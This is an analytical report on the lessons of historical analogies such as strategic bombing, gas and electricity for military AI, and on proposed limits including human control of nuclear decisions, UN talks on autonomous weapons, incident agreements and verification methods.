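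A list of similarities and differences between two wars is of little use if its author has already decided what it should show. George Ball, a senior American diplomat, had been using France's 1954 defeat at Dien Bien Phu as a warning about Vietnam. In June 1965 President Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, compared the American position with that of France in 1954 and replied that France had been a colonial power with a public divided over the war. Those differences were real, although the American public was also divided within three years. They did not change the main military problem, which was an enemy that could outlast a foreign army.

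### A test for analogies

This research suggests four conditions for trusting a lesson from history:

- The same cause is at work in both cases, not just a similar sequence of events.
- The facts that the lesson depends on are well established.
- Nobody picked the case because of how it ended.
- No known difference between the cases would reverse the lesson.

The choice of historical cases can distort estimates of the risk of escalation. Suppose that 100 stray attacks occur in various wars and five lead to escalation. Historians write about all five, but about only 19 of the other 95. Someone who reads all their books will find 24 cases, five of which escalated, and put the risk at about 21 per cent when it is really 5 per cent.

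A difference in circumstances can reverse the lesson of a historical analogy, as Japan's experience with firearms shows. Scharre and Lamberth describe how the Tokugawa government ordered gunsmiths to move to a single city in 1607 and then authorised almost no orders except its own. Guns mattered little in Japan for the next 250 years, but this is weak evidence that a state with armed rivals can give up an effective weapon, because the government had just ended a long period of civil war and faced no serious armed rival. When American warships with 64-pound cannon entered Tokyo Bay in 1853, Japan's coastal guns fired shot of only six to eight pounds, and the country soon began modernising its forces. A government whose rivals are adopting AI is closer to Japan's position in 1853 than in 1607.

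### Testing the lessons of strategic bombing

The lesson people most often draw from 1940 for AI is that an accident can destroy a limit both sides want to keep. But historians dispute whether Germany would have bombed London without the stray raid of 24 August. The lesson also relies on a case people remember because of what followed, whereas few remember the gas incident at Jasło in 1939, which did not lead to escalation. Accidental escalation may still be a serious danger for automated forces, but theory and the flash crash of 2010 are better evidence for it than the London raid.

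One lesson from past wars is that armed forces under pressure stretch the definition of a permitted target. Britain did so over nearly two years, and American commanders in Korea within months. Their written orders survive, so the facts are well established. Both did it because they needed results when other methods were failing, which could happen in any war.

The accuracy of modern weapons weakens this lesson but does not reverse it. British crews attacked whole towns partly because they could not hit a factory at night, whereas a modern guided weapon can hit a single building. Accuracy mattered less in Korea, where MacArthur widened the target list because China had entered the war. Scharre expects similar pressure on limits for AI. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, he said that armed forces may not end up using AI the way they start, because restrictions tend to fall away once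 a war becomes urgent.

### Bombing and AI compared

| | Bombing in 1940 | Military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Can the enemy see a breach? | Yes, within hours, though not whether it was deliberate | Often not, if the limit concerns software |
| What does the limit cover? | Which targets crews may attack | Often how a decision is made, and by whom |
| Can both sides retaliate? | Yes, though Germany could drop more bombs | They can copy the breach, but that may not hurt the other side much |
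| How well is the weapon's value known? | Poorly, and many expected too much of it | Poorly, except in a few uses |
| How fast do events move? | Two weeks from the stray bombs to the attack on London | Seconds in some exchanges of fire, but days for many political decisions |

The most important difference may be whether a breach is visible. Scharre and Lamberth point out that a missile guided by advanced software can look the same as one without it. Even if inspectors examined the software, its owner could change it after they left. Suppose Southland promises that an officer will approve every strike. Northland's leaders see only the explosions, and cannot tell whether an officer studied a target, glanced at it or never saw it. But if Southland instead promises to leave Northland's early-warning radars alone, Northland will know when Southland breaks that promise.

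Fear of reprisal is also a weaker restraint when the rule being broken is about how decisions are made. When Germany bombed London, Britain could harm Germany in return by bombing Berlin. If Northland stops asking officers to approve attacks, Southland can do the same, but this hurts Northland only if it makes Southland's forces more effective.

The military value of AI is still uncertain, which makes it more like gas in 1915 or bombing in 1939 than gas in 1939. By 1939, governments had learned from the First World War how little gas achieved, but many still expected bombing to win wars. Scharre and Lamberth warn that states are reluctant to give up a weapon whose value they do not yet know, particularly one they regard as "game-changing". They expect views of AI to become more realistic as armed forces use it, though by then it may be too deeply built into those forces to remove.

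The difference in speed between wars fought with AI and earlier wars is important, but the bombing raids of 1940 give little reason to think that more time would be enough to prevent escalation. The British and German governments had days to think between raids, and both ordered larger ones.

Two lessons from earlier limits on weapons still apply to AI. A limit is more likely to last if it is simple and each side can see whether the other is keeping it. For AI, that favours limits on what armed forces attack over limits on how their software works. The history also suggests that "no AI" could not work as "no gas" did. Scharre and Lamberth compare it to a promise of "no industrialization" in the late 19th century, which would have left governments arguing over whether civilian trains could carry troops.

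Some analogies avoid these problems because they are used to support narrower claims. In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence to Modern Weaponry* (Boyd, Conn and Trabucco, 2025), Lena Trabucco draws only regulatory lessons from the history of gas and expanding bullets, and denies that either weapon is technically comparable to AI. Governments banned expanding bullets in 1899, but many colonial powers then argued that the ban applied only to wars between European nations. States could read a rule on AI just as narrowly if it doesn't specify which wars it covers.

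Lonergan recommends learning from cyber operations, which resemble AI in their secrecy, their wide range of uses and the large role of private companies. Great powers have struggled to deter hacking in general but have done better at deterring particular attacks in particular situations. The causes at work are more alike in this analogy than in the one with bombing, because rivals cannot easily see what either AI or hacking software can do. The facts are less well established, though, because governments conceal many cyber operations. Hacking also rarely kills anyone, so restraint may be easier than it would be in a war.

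### What Douhet and Trenchard expected

Experts have also badly misjudged new weapons in the past. During the First World War, Germany carried out 51 airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids on Britain. Scharre and Lamberth say that the air attacks killed about 1,400 people, compared with about 700,000 soldiers from the British Isles who died in the war. The raids achieved little militarily but caused so much fear in London that it became known as "Zeppelinitis".

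Giulio Douhet expected heavier bombing to cause "a complete breakdown in social order", after which people would rise up and demand peace. Hugh Trenchard claimed, apparently without evidence, that bombing had twenty times as much effect on morale as on material things. In 1937 British planners thought that two months of German bombing might kill 600,000 people. German bombs and missiles killed about 60,000 British civilians during the whole Second World War.

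The RAF estimated that bombing had destroyed at least 40 per cent of each of more than 20 German cities. Civilian morale suffered but did not collapse in either country, and neither population forced its government to make peace. Most people kept working. In Germany the police also made it very dangerous to demand an end to the war.

Douhet and Trenchard relied too heavily on a vivid case, the panic they had seen when air raids were new. They assumed that more bombs would produce more panic until society broke down. They underestimated people's ability to adapt and how much governments could do with shelters, evacuation and air defences.

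Bombing did have some effect, even though the forecasts about it failed. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) quotes an official American survey which judged that systematic attacks on Germany's electricity supply would have severely crippled its war industry, but the Allies gave those attacks lower priority as the campaign went on. The forecasts failed mainly because they assumed that physical damage would produce a particular political result. A prediction that AI-aided strikes will make an enemy's government give in depends on the same assumption.

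### Nuclear weapons and electricity as models

Nuclear weapons are an imperfect model for AI, though a tempting one because they changed military strategy within a few years. AI has many more uses than nuclear weapons did, and it spreads through ordinary commerce, whereas only a handful of states could build nuclear weapons. The whole world also saw what those weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while governments have had no comparable demonstration of what AI could do in a major war.

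Scharre told the Carnegie Council in 2024 that the nuclear comparison is still useful for thinking about control. States slowed the spread of nuclear weapons partly by restricting uranium and plutonium. Developers of advanced AI also depend on a scarce physical input, tens of thousands of specialised chips, which were then made in Taiwan with technology from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. Scharre added that controls on these chips would not affect 99 per cent of AI applications. The small Russian drone that hit Zaporizhzhia in 2026 carried a computer costing a few hundred dollars. The nuclear analogy therefore fits the development of the most powerful models much better than weapons at the front.

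Scharre also objected to the phrase "AI arms race", which implies a comparison with the Cold War. By the best independent estimates available in 2024, the US military was spending about 1 per cent of its budget on AI, which Scharre said was too little to make AI even a priority. Companies and governments were competing over the technology, but that is different from an arms race, in which two militaries each build more weapons because the other has.

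Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine. How a military uses such a broad technology may matter more than who invents it. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first expected its planes mainly to spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies turned carriers into floating airfields and transformed naval warfare.

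Horowitz saw two ways for military AI to spread. If it stayed close to commercial AI, it would spread quickly and narrow the gap between strong and weak armed forces. If the most important uses came out of military research or needed very expensive computing, the leaders would keep their advantage. Both now seem to be happening, depending on the use. Many countries can buy the parts for a drone that guides itself, but few have the satellites, data and networks behind a system like Maven.

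Ding and Dafoe use the history of electricity to argue that AI will spread through armed forces slowly and favour countries with strong civilian industries. Practical generators appeared in the 1870s, but American factories saw the full benefit only in the 1920s, after they had changed their layouts and given each machine its own motor. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about 15 years to adopt it fully, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship.

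Russia's trouble with electrical technology shows the advantage of a strong industrial base. Its army promoted electrical research and was the country's largest buyer of electrical technology, but Russian industry depended on foreign suppliers for important parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans learned Russian marching orders from poorly protected messages and captured about 100,000 men. Ding and Dafoe contrast this with submarines, a much narrower technology in which Russia was closer to Britain's level. This suggests that Russia's problem was not just general backwardness, though one country and two technologies are too few to prove it.

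Predictions about electricity in war were mostly wrong. Writers expected rays that would destroy whole armies, and in 1904 Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who championed electrical equipment, wrote that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Electricity mattered most in communications. In 1917 British codebreakers read the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. Its publication helped bring the United States into the war, though German submarine attacks were also a major reason. AI could likewise affect escalation more through intelligence and planning than through autonomous weapons.

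A weakness of the electricity analogy is that it assumes AI will change almost everything. People call electricity a general-purpose technology because it did so. A sceptic could instead choose the Perceptron, a machine the US Navy presented in 1958. According to Boyd and colleagues, The New York Times reported that it was expected to walk, talk, see and write before long. It did none of these things, and funding and interest collapsed. But today's AI can see, talk and write, so the Perceptron's promoters were wrong more about timing than about what machines could eventually do.

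Ding and Dafoe recognise the limits of arguing from one case, and note that electricity had nothing like the autonomy of some AI systems. Their timetable looks too slow. In 2021 they suggested that AI's largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s, counting from the start of the current wave of AI in the early 2010s. By early 2026 American planners were using AI to help choose targets on the first day of a major air campaign. This early use does not refute them, because navies also used radio in war decades before electricity had spread through every service. But unlike electricity, AI can help with its own adoption, because language models can write some of the software that armed forces need to use it. That could shorten the delay considerably.

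The timetable would be even less reliable if AI advanced as far as some developers expect. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, many leaders of AI companies believe that models will keep improving predictably as they get larger. If they are right, AI that surpasses people in every field could arrive within three to five years and transform relations between states. The history of electricity is no guide to such a system, because electricity does not make decisions.

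### Has AI changed what bombing can achieve?

Arquilla argues that the bombing of Iran in 2026 repeated an old American mistake, this time using more advanced software. According to Arquilla, US Air Force leaders hope that AI will let bombing alone win wars, as General Billy Mitchell predicted in the 1920s. An Air Force initiative called Dragon aims to hit 1,000 targets an hour. Arquilla replies that earlier campaigns did not fail because they were too slow. The United States dropped more bombs on North Vietnam than fell on Nazi Germany and still lost the war. In Afghanistan in 2001, the Taliban survived several weeks of strategic bombing and fell only after American aircraft began to support local fighters on the ground.

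The argument from past bombing campaigns is strong because the same cause is at work in the new one. Bombing can win a war by itself only if it persuades a government to give in. Software that finds targets faster does not directly change what that government is willing to accept.

Arquilla's choice of cases is easier to criticise. Most are wars in which the United States wanted to defeat a determined enemy or change its government, and bombing may work better when the demand is smaller. Arquilla accepts that 78 days of bombing in 1999 contributed to Serbia's decision to leave Kosovo, even though it did negligible damage to Serbian ground forces. In 1995, about three weeks of NATO bombing also helped persuade the Bosnian Serbs to negotiate, although they were also losing ground to Croatian and Bosnian armies.

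Defenders of the Iran campaign could also object to judging it by whether Iran gave in, because destroying factories and launchers can delay Iran's nuclear and missile programmes without any agreement. They could add that AI might help planners choose better targets, which the Allies failed to do in Germany, according to the American survey of the bombing there. The war so far gives little support to the argument about targets, since Iran kept fighting even after American commanders had nearly run out of them.

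Arquilla sees the AI drones in Ukraine that finish an attack without a pilot as a real advance in air warfare, because they support forces in battle. This view matches the record of the Second World War, when aircraft were highly effective alongside armies and navies but failed to break civilian morale.

### The illusion of control

Ferguson (2025), a US Army officer and historian, makes a broader argument about uncrewed forces in *Ghost in the Machine*. Ferguson says that new weapons repeatedly lead governments to believe they can keep a war cheap and controlled. After 1945 American newspapers wrote of "push-button warfare", but within a few years soldiers were fighting from foxholes in Korea. In 1964 Pentagon planners thought they could adjust the tempo of bombing in Vietnam as needed. The general who planned the 2003 invasion of Iraq expected to fight with technology that had seemed like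 science fiction ten years earlier, yet Iraq and Afghanistan each eventually required more than 100,000 American troops.

Ferguson concludes that machines will make wars easier to start and harder to stop, because a government that loses few of its own people faces less pressure to make peace. Between 2017 and 2019 the United States carried out at least 108 air strikes in Somalia with little public debate. These strikes support the claim that governments use force more readily when their own people are safe, but they are weaker evidence about escalation between strong states, because the group under attack had no comparable way to hit back.

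An enemy that cannot hurt the people who operate the machines may also look for easier victims. Ferguson expects attacks on engineers, factory workers and other civilians. Such attacks would seriously widen a war. As an example, Ferguson cites a plot that American and German intelligence agencies foiled in 2024, in which Russia planned to kill the head of a German arms company that supplied Ukraine. But the example does not show that uncrewed weapons were the reason for the plot, since a company that supplies an enemy with any weapons can become a target.

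Ferguson's historical cases all involve promises of control that failed, so they cannot show how often such promises fail. They also mostly concern the number of soldiers needed to hold territory or defeat insurgents. The experiments with drone losses provide some evidence against the analogies, since planners responded more mildly to losing a drone than to losing a crewed plane.

Another reply is that autonomous machines could behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do. Ferguson cites Ronald Arkin, a robotics researcher at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who believes this. Machines do not panic or take revenge for dead friends, so they might commit fewer of the atrocities that provoke reprisals. But machines that obey the laws of war could still escalate a conflict inadvertently.

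## What agreements on military AI could limit

By December 2026, governments had discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations for more than ten years without starting to negotiate a treaty. They had made more progress on a few narrower promises, mostly about nuclear weapons. Past arms control helps explain the difference.

### What makes a limit work

Scharre and Lamberth ask whether states want a limit and, if they do, whether it can work. States weigh a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness", which includes the injuries it causes, the danger to civilians and the risk that it will make a crisis less stable. Military value usually counts for more. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than gas, but the states that have them keep them because they are so effective.

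For a limit to work, states must understand what it forbids, be able to obey it in war, and be able to tell whether others are obeying it. It also helps if only a few states have to agree. The 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently does well on several of these criteria. Armed forces gave up little, because they can still use "dazzlers", which blind people only temporarily. The ban defines the forbidden weapons by their purpose, so negotiators did not have to predict how lasers would develop.

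Whether an agreement was legally binding mattered little in the cases Scharre and Lamberth studied. States have broken binding treaties in wartime but kept to informal arrangements such as the Australia Group, which restricts exports useful for making chemical and biological weapons. Complicated rules can work between two states in peacetime, as they did in American and Soviet treaties on nuclear missiles, but each government could count the other's launchers from satellites.

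These criteria come from cases whose outcomes were already known, so they are more useful for finding a proposal's weak point than for predicting its success. They give different results for each of four current proposals.

| Proposal | Military value given up | Is the line clear? | Can a rival see a breach? | States needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | Little, for most states | Yes for the launch order, less so for warning and advice | No | The nine with nuclear weapons |
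| No autonomous weapons that target people | Considerable, and rising | Partly | Rarely | Many |
| Rules for incidents between autonomous systems | Very little | Yes, if they cover behaviour | Usually | Two at a time |
| Limits on AI decision support | A great deal | No | Almost never | Many |

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". American and Chinese experts had already agreed on this aim in unofficial talks, according to Brookings (2025), the American think tank that helped to run them. The experts also wrote a shared glossary, because they could not understand each other's views without common definitions. Lonergan (2026) reports in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that after Xi visited the White House in September 2026,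 the Chinese government said more broadly in its account of the visit that "AI must be kept under human control".

A computer that could launch missiles by itself would plainly break the 2024 promise to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but a president who ordered a launch because software had wrongly reported an attack would not. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States went further and promised human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" such decisions. That wording covers warning and advice, where AI is more likely to cause harm, but it is harder to apply because warning centres have relied on computers for decades.

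Rivals could not verify either promise, but a government would gain little by breaking one. A secret machine for automatic retaliation cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know it exists. But the Soviet Union kept its Perimeter system secret, which suggests that a government may want such a machine to reassure itself that it could retaliate after losing its leaders.

Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states that have made some kind of pledge on human control, but they have not adopted a common text. Israel and North Korea would be especially hard to include in one. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it can hardly promise how it would use them. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law calls for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system, though this may refer to standing orders for officers rather than software. Stokes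 (2025) suggested that Trump and Xi extend the 2024 agreement to other nuclear powers and have their governments work out how to implement and verify it.

### Autonomous weapons that target people

The main UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also contains the ban on blinding lasers. Its 128 member states act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Geo News, 2026). In November the members met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked them for one with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026).

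*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account of the conference, describes how the proposal was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft called for negotiating an "instrument" whose legal force was undecided. Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

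A UN arms conference decided that a group of experts will draft a text on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028, and that states will then choose whether to make it binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them. The coalition's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports wider support in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto but resolutions do not bind anyone.

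The campaigners particularly want to prohibit autonomous weapons that attack people. Such a ban would let navies keep their automatic defences against missiles. Like the ban on blinding lasers, it would depend on what a weapon is for. But autonomous weapons that attack people are becoming more useful militarily. In Ukraine, for example, a drone that could find soldiers by itself could continue its attack after jamming had cut off its pilot.

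The line between targeting people and targeting objects is also less clear than it sounds. A drone that targets trucks will kill their drivers, and a treaty would have to specify whether that counts as targeting people. Scharre and Lamberth found that the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions dealt with such problems in their definitions. The main articles read like total bans, which helped to stigmatise the weapons, while the definitions contained the exceptions that states had insisted on.

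States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as others did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of both treaties. Crootof, whom Scharre and Lamberth quote, doubts that a ban can count as successful if the states that produce or use the weapon do not join. Members can also leave when they feel threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty, mainly because they feared Russia.

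### Rules for incidents between machines

Horowitz's proposed agreement on autonomous incidents is modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 after a series of collisions and mock attacks. The 1972 agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's ships, use agreed signals and not aim guns or missiles at them. Officers from the two navies met every year to discuss complaints. Neither side had to give up ships or weapons, and each could see for itself whether the other was following the rules.

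An agreement on autonomous systems could set similar rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft. It might set a minimum distance from crewed vessels, require markings or signals that show a craft is operating by itself, and keep armed drones out of certain waters. It could also require each side to report quickly when it loses control of a machine. If Northland and Southland had signed one, Northland would have warned Southland as soon as its drone went off course and shared the planned route. Southland might still have suspected a trick, but it could have compared the explanation with earlier reports and its own radar records.

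India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but the agreement does not cover cruise missiles, such as the BrahMos that India fired by mistake in 2022. A rule about accidents would have to cover any weapon a state loses control of, even one that fits no existing category.

No pair of rivals is known to have signed an agreement on autonomous incidents. The closest is a channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026. The White House said it would be for "SI incidents", short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, while the Chinese government called them "AI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither term specifies what counts as an incident, which might include a drone crossing a border or a hacking program escaping from a laboratory.

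On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that a new dialogue between the US and Chinese governments was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected them to discuss how to test advanced models and keep human judgment in command. Lonergan points out that these arrangements include no verification or enforcement and would not slow either country's work on AI. Lonergan therefore regards them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures reduce the risk of unwanted war by making rivals more transparent to each other.

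A channel is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The new channel also doesn't cover any other pair of rivals, such as India and Pakistan or Russia and NATO.

### Decision support and broad declarations

Limits on AI decision support have the weakest prospects of the four. The software is very useful, an enemy cannot see it, and nobody has found a clear line between a program that sorts satellite images and one that in effect picks targets. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, a 2025 paper, finds that even the difference between older autonomous weapons and newer AI systems is poorly defined and missing from existing treaties.

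Governments have instead agreed on good practice. The United States launched its Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023. It asks states to review the legality of AI systems, make them auditable, test them, train their users and keep acceptable levels of human judgment, according to a summary by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023). The first version also called for human control of nuclear decisions, but the version that other governments endorsed in November 2023 left this out. By the end of 2024 more than 50 states had endorsed the declaration, but not China or Russia.

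CNAS regards the declaration's broad language as a strength because many countries can accept it. The same language is a weakness by Scharre and Lamberth's criteria, since a government could endorse the declaration and change very little. The declaration is more useful as a description of what a careful military does than as a limit on what an enemy may do.

The British prime minister's office said in November 2026 that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of incidents and independent checks. The plan concerns AI in general, so it is unclear how far it would apply to armed forces. The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and India, but not Pakistan, Israel, North Korea or Iran.

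Robin Geiss, of the UN's disarmament research institute, considers a global convention on military AI unrealistic for now. Yang (2026), in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*, reports that Geiss instead suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define. The moratorium would work only if the United States and China could each detect when the other crossed a threshold. In October the institute announced a forum that would write a common set of terms and voluntary guidelines for companies designing military AI, according to Global Issues.

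Limits on targets may do more to restrain decision-support software than limits on the software itself. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. A military could load such a list into its targeting software and block it from proposing those sites. The other side could detect a breach without needing to know whether a person or a machine had chosen the target.

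Such lists would leave out missiles whose safety depends on hiding, because no government will hand over their locations. A list also protects a site only if somebody keeps it up to date, which the American military failed to do for the school at Minab.

### Why inspection is not enough

Suppose Northland and Southland agree that an officer must approve every attack on people. Southland's inspectors cannot check this by looking at Northland's drones, so they ask to examine the software. Northland hesitates because code that shows how a drone recognises soldiers also shows how to fool it.

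Even if the software passes inspection, Northland can change it on thousands of drones in one night. This was less of a problem for inspectors of nuclear missiles, because a new silo takes months to build and satellites can photograph the work.

If a drone later kills a Southland patrol, code recovered from the wreckage could show that the drone was able to attack by itself, but not whether an officer had approved this attack.

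An agreement could limit where and for how long a weapon may search for targets. If Northland promises that its drones will attack only inside a declared area, and only for thirty minutes after launch, Southland can detect some breaches with radar or from where the drones explode. The Pentagon's directive already requires tests of such limits. A limit on area reduces the harm a faulty machine can do, though it does not prove that an officer chose each target.

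Northland could also log who approved each attack. To show that it had not rewritten the logs later, it could give a neutral country a cryptographic hash of the day's log every day, without revealing the log. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. If Southland later complained about an attack, Northland could disclose that day's log, and the neutral country could confirm that it matched the hash. This would expose later tampering, but not entries that were false when first recorded. It also would not show whether an officer had examined a strike before approving it.

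Notifications and hotlines help a government interpret what it sees a rival do. The rival might announce a drone exercise in advance or report a lost machine. Neither message would prove that the rival is telling the truth, but if it sent a false report, it might not be believed after a real accident. A neutral team could also investigate complaints, as UN inspectors did during the 1984 truce between Iran and Iraq on attacking towns.

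Scharre and Lamberth note that many agreements, including the Geneva Protocol on gas, had no formal inspections. States still need to observe what their rivals do, but they can use their own satellites or intelligence services. They would have to rely on spies or defectors to check whether a rival follows a rule about how officers approve attacks.

### Restraint without an agreement

A government can also limit its own weapons without a treaty. During the First World War, the German army withdrew a saw-backed bayonet after reports that enemy soldiers were torturing and killing men found with one. The bayonet had become more of a danger than a help to the soldiers carrying it. A military might restrict an unreliable AI system for a similar reason, since a weapon that misidentifies aircraft can kill its own side's pilots.

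National directives such as the Pentagon's are one form of self-restraint. A government can adopt them without waiting for its rivals, but it can also change them without anyone else's consent. Rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when they may use force, can be more specific and can interrupt the automatic exchange of attacks that drives a flash war. Southland could let its batteries shoot down incoming drones automatically but require an officer's approval to attack the launch site. An automatic exchange would then stop after the first reply, even if Northland had no such rule. The rule would put Southland at a disadvantage if Northland kept launching drones while the officer deliberated.

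Governments sometimes delay an action so that a rival will not misread it. The United States postponed an intercontinental missile test in March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, and another that August, during a crisis over Taiwan. Armed forces could similarly delay a software update or an exercise with autonomous weapons when tension is high.

Companies also set limits, with mixed results. In 2018, after employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven and promised not to develop AI for weapons. Other companies continued the work, and Google dropped its promise in 2025. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic's limits did not rule out decision support, and American planners reportedly used Claude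 to suggest targets in Iran.

A company's refusal has the most effect when the military has no good alternative supplier, which is more likely for the most advanced models than for the software in a small drone. Even then, the refusal limits only one side in a war, since an American company cannot decide what a Chinese or Russian company sells.

### The military cost of limits

The main argument against these limits is that a military that follows them could lose battles. CNAS (2021) observes that armed forces generally pursue any technology that might help them fight, because they don't want weaker capabilities than their rivals. A ship that must wait for an officer to approve each shot may not survive an attack by dozens of missiles. An army that obeys a limit is also at a disadvantage if its opponent secretly ignores it. RAND's wargame gives the argument some support, because the more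 cautious side let its opponent choose when to escalate.

This objection is strong against a general ban on autonomy but weaker against narrower limits. A government that never wanted to give up human control of nuclear weapons sacrifices little by promising to keep it. Setting up a hotline requires almost no sacrifice. Limits on autonomous attacks on people can exempt missile defences, where seconds matter most.

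Human review of planned strikes may also require fewer people than its critics fear. At the first month's average of about 430 targets a day in Iran, 18 teams working around the clock could have spent a full hour on each target. The thousand or so targets of the first day would have needed about 42 teams, or fewer if they had started before the war. Those numbers are small for a campaign of that size, and an hour of review might have been enough to find the school at Minab.

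Delaying a strike for review is much riskier when the target is about to move. An hour's delay could let a missile launcher escape and fire on a city. A military could keep a faster procedure for such targets, but commanders would then have a reason to label more targets urgent, much as commanders in Korea came to call whole villages military targets. The exception would need its own limit, such as a short list of weapons that qualify as urgent targets, and someone outside the chain of command to check how often officers use it.
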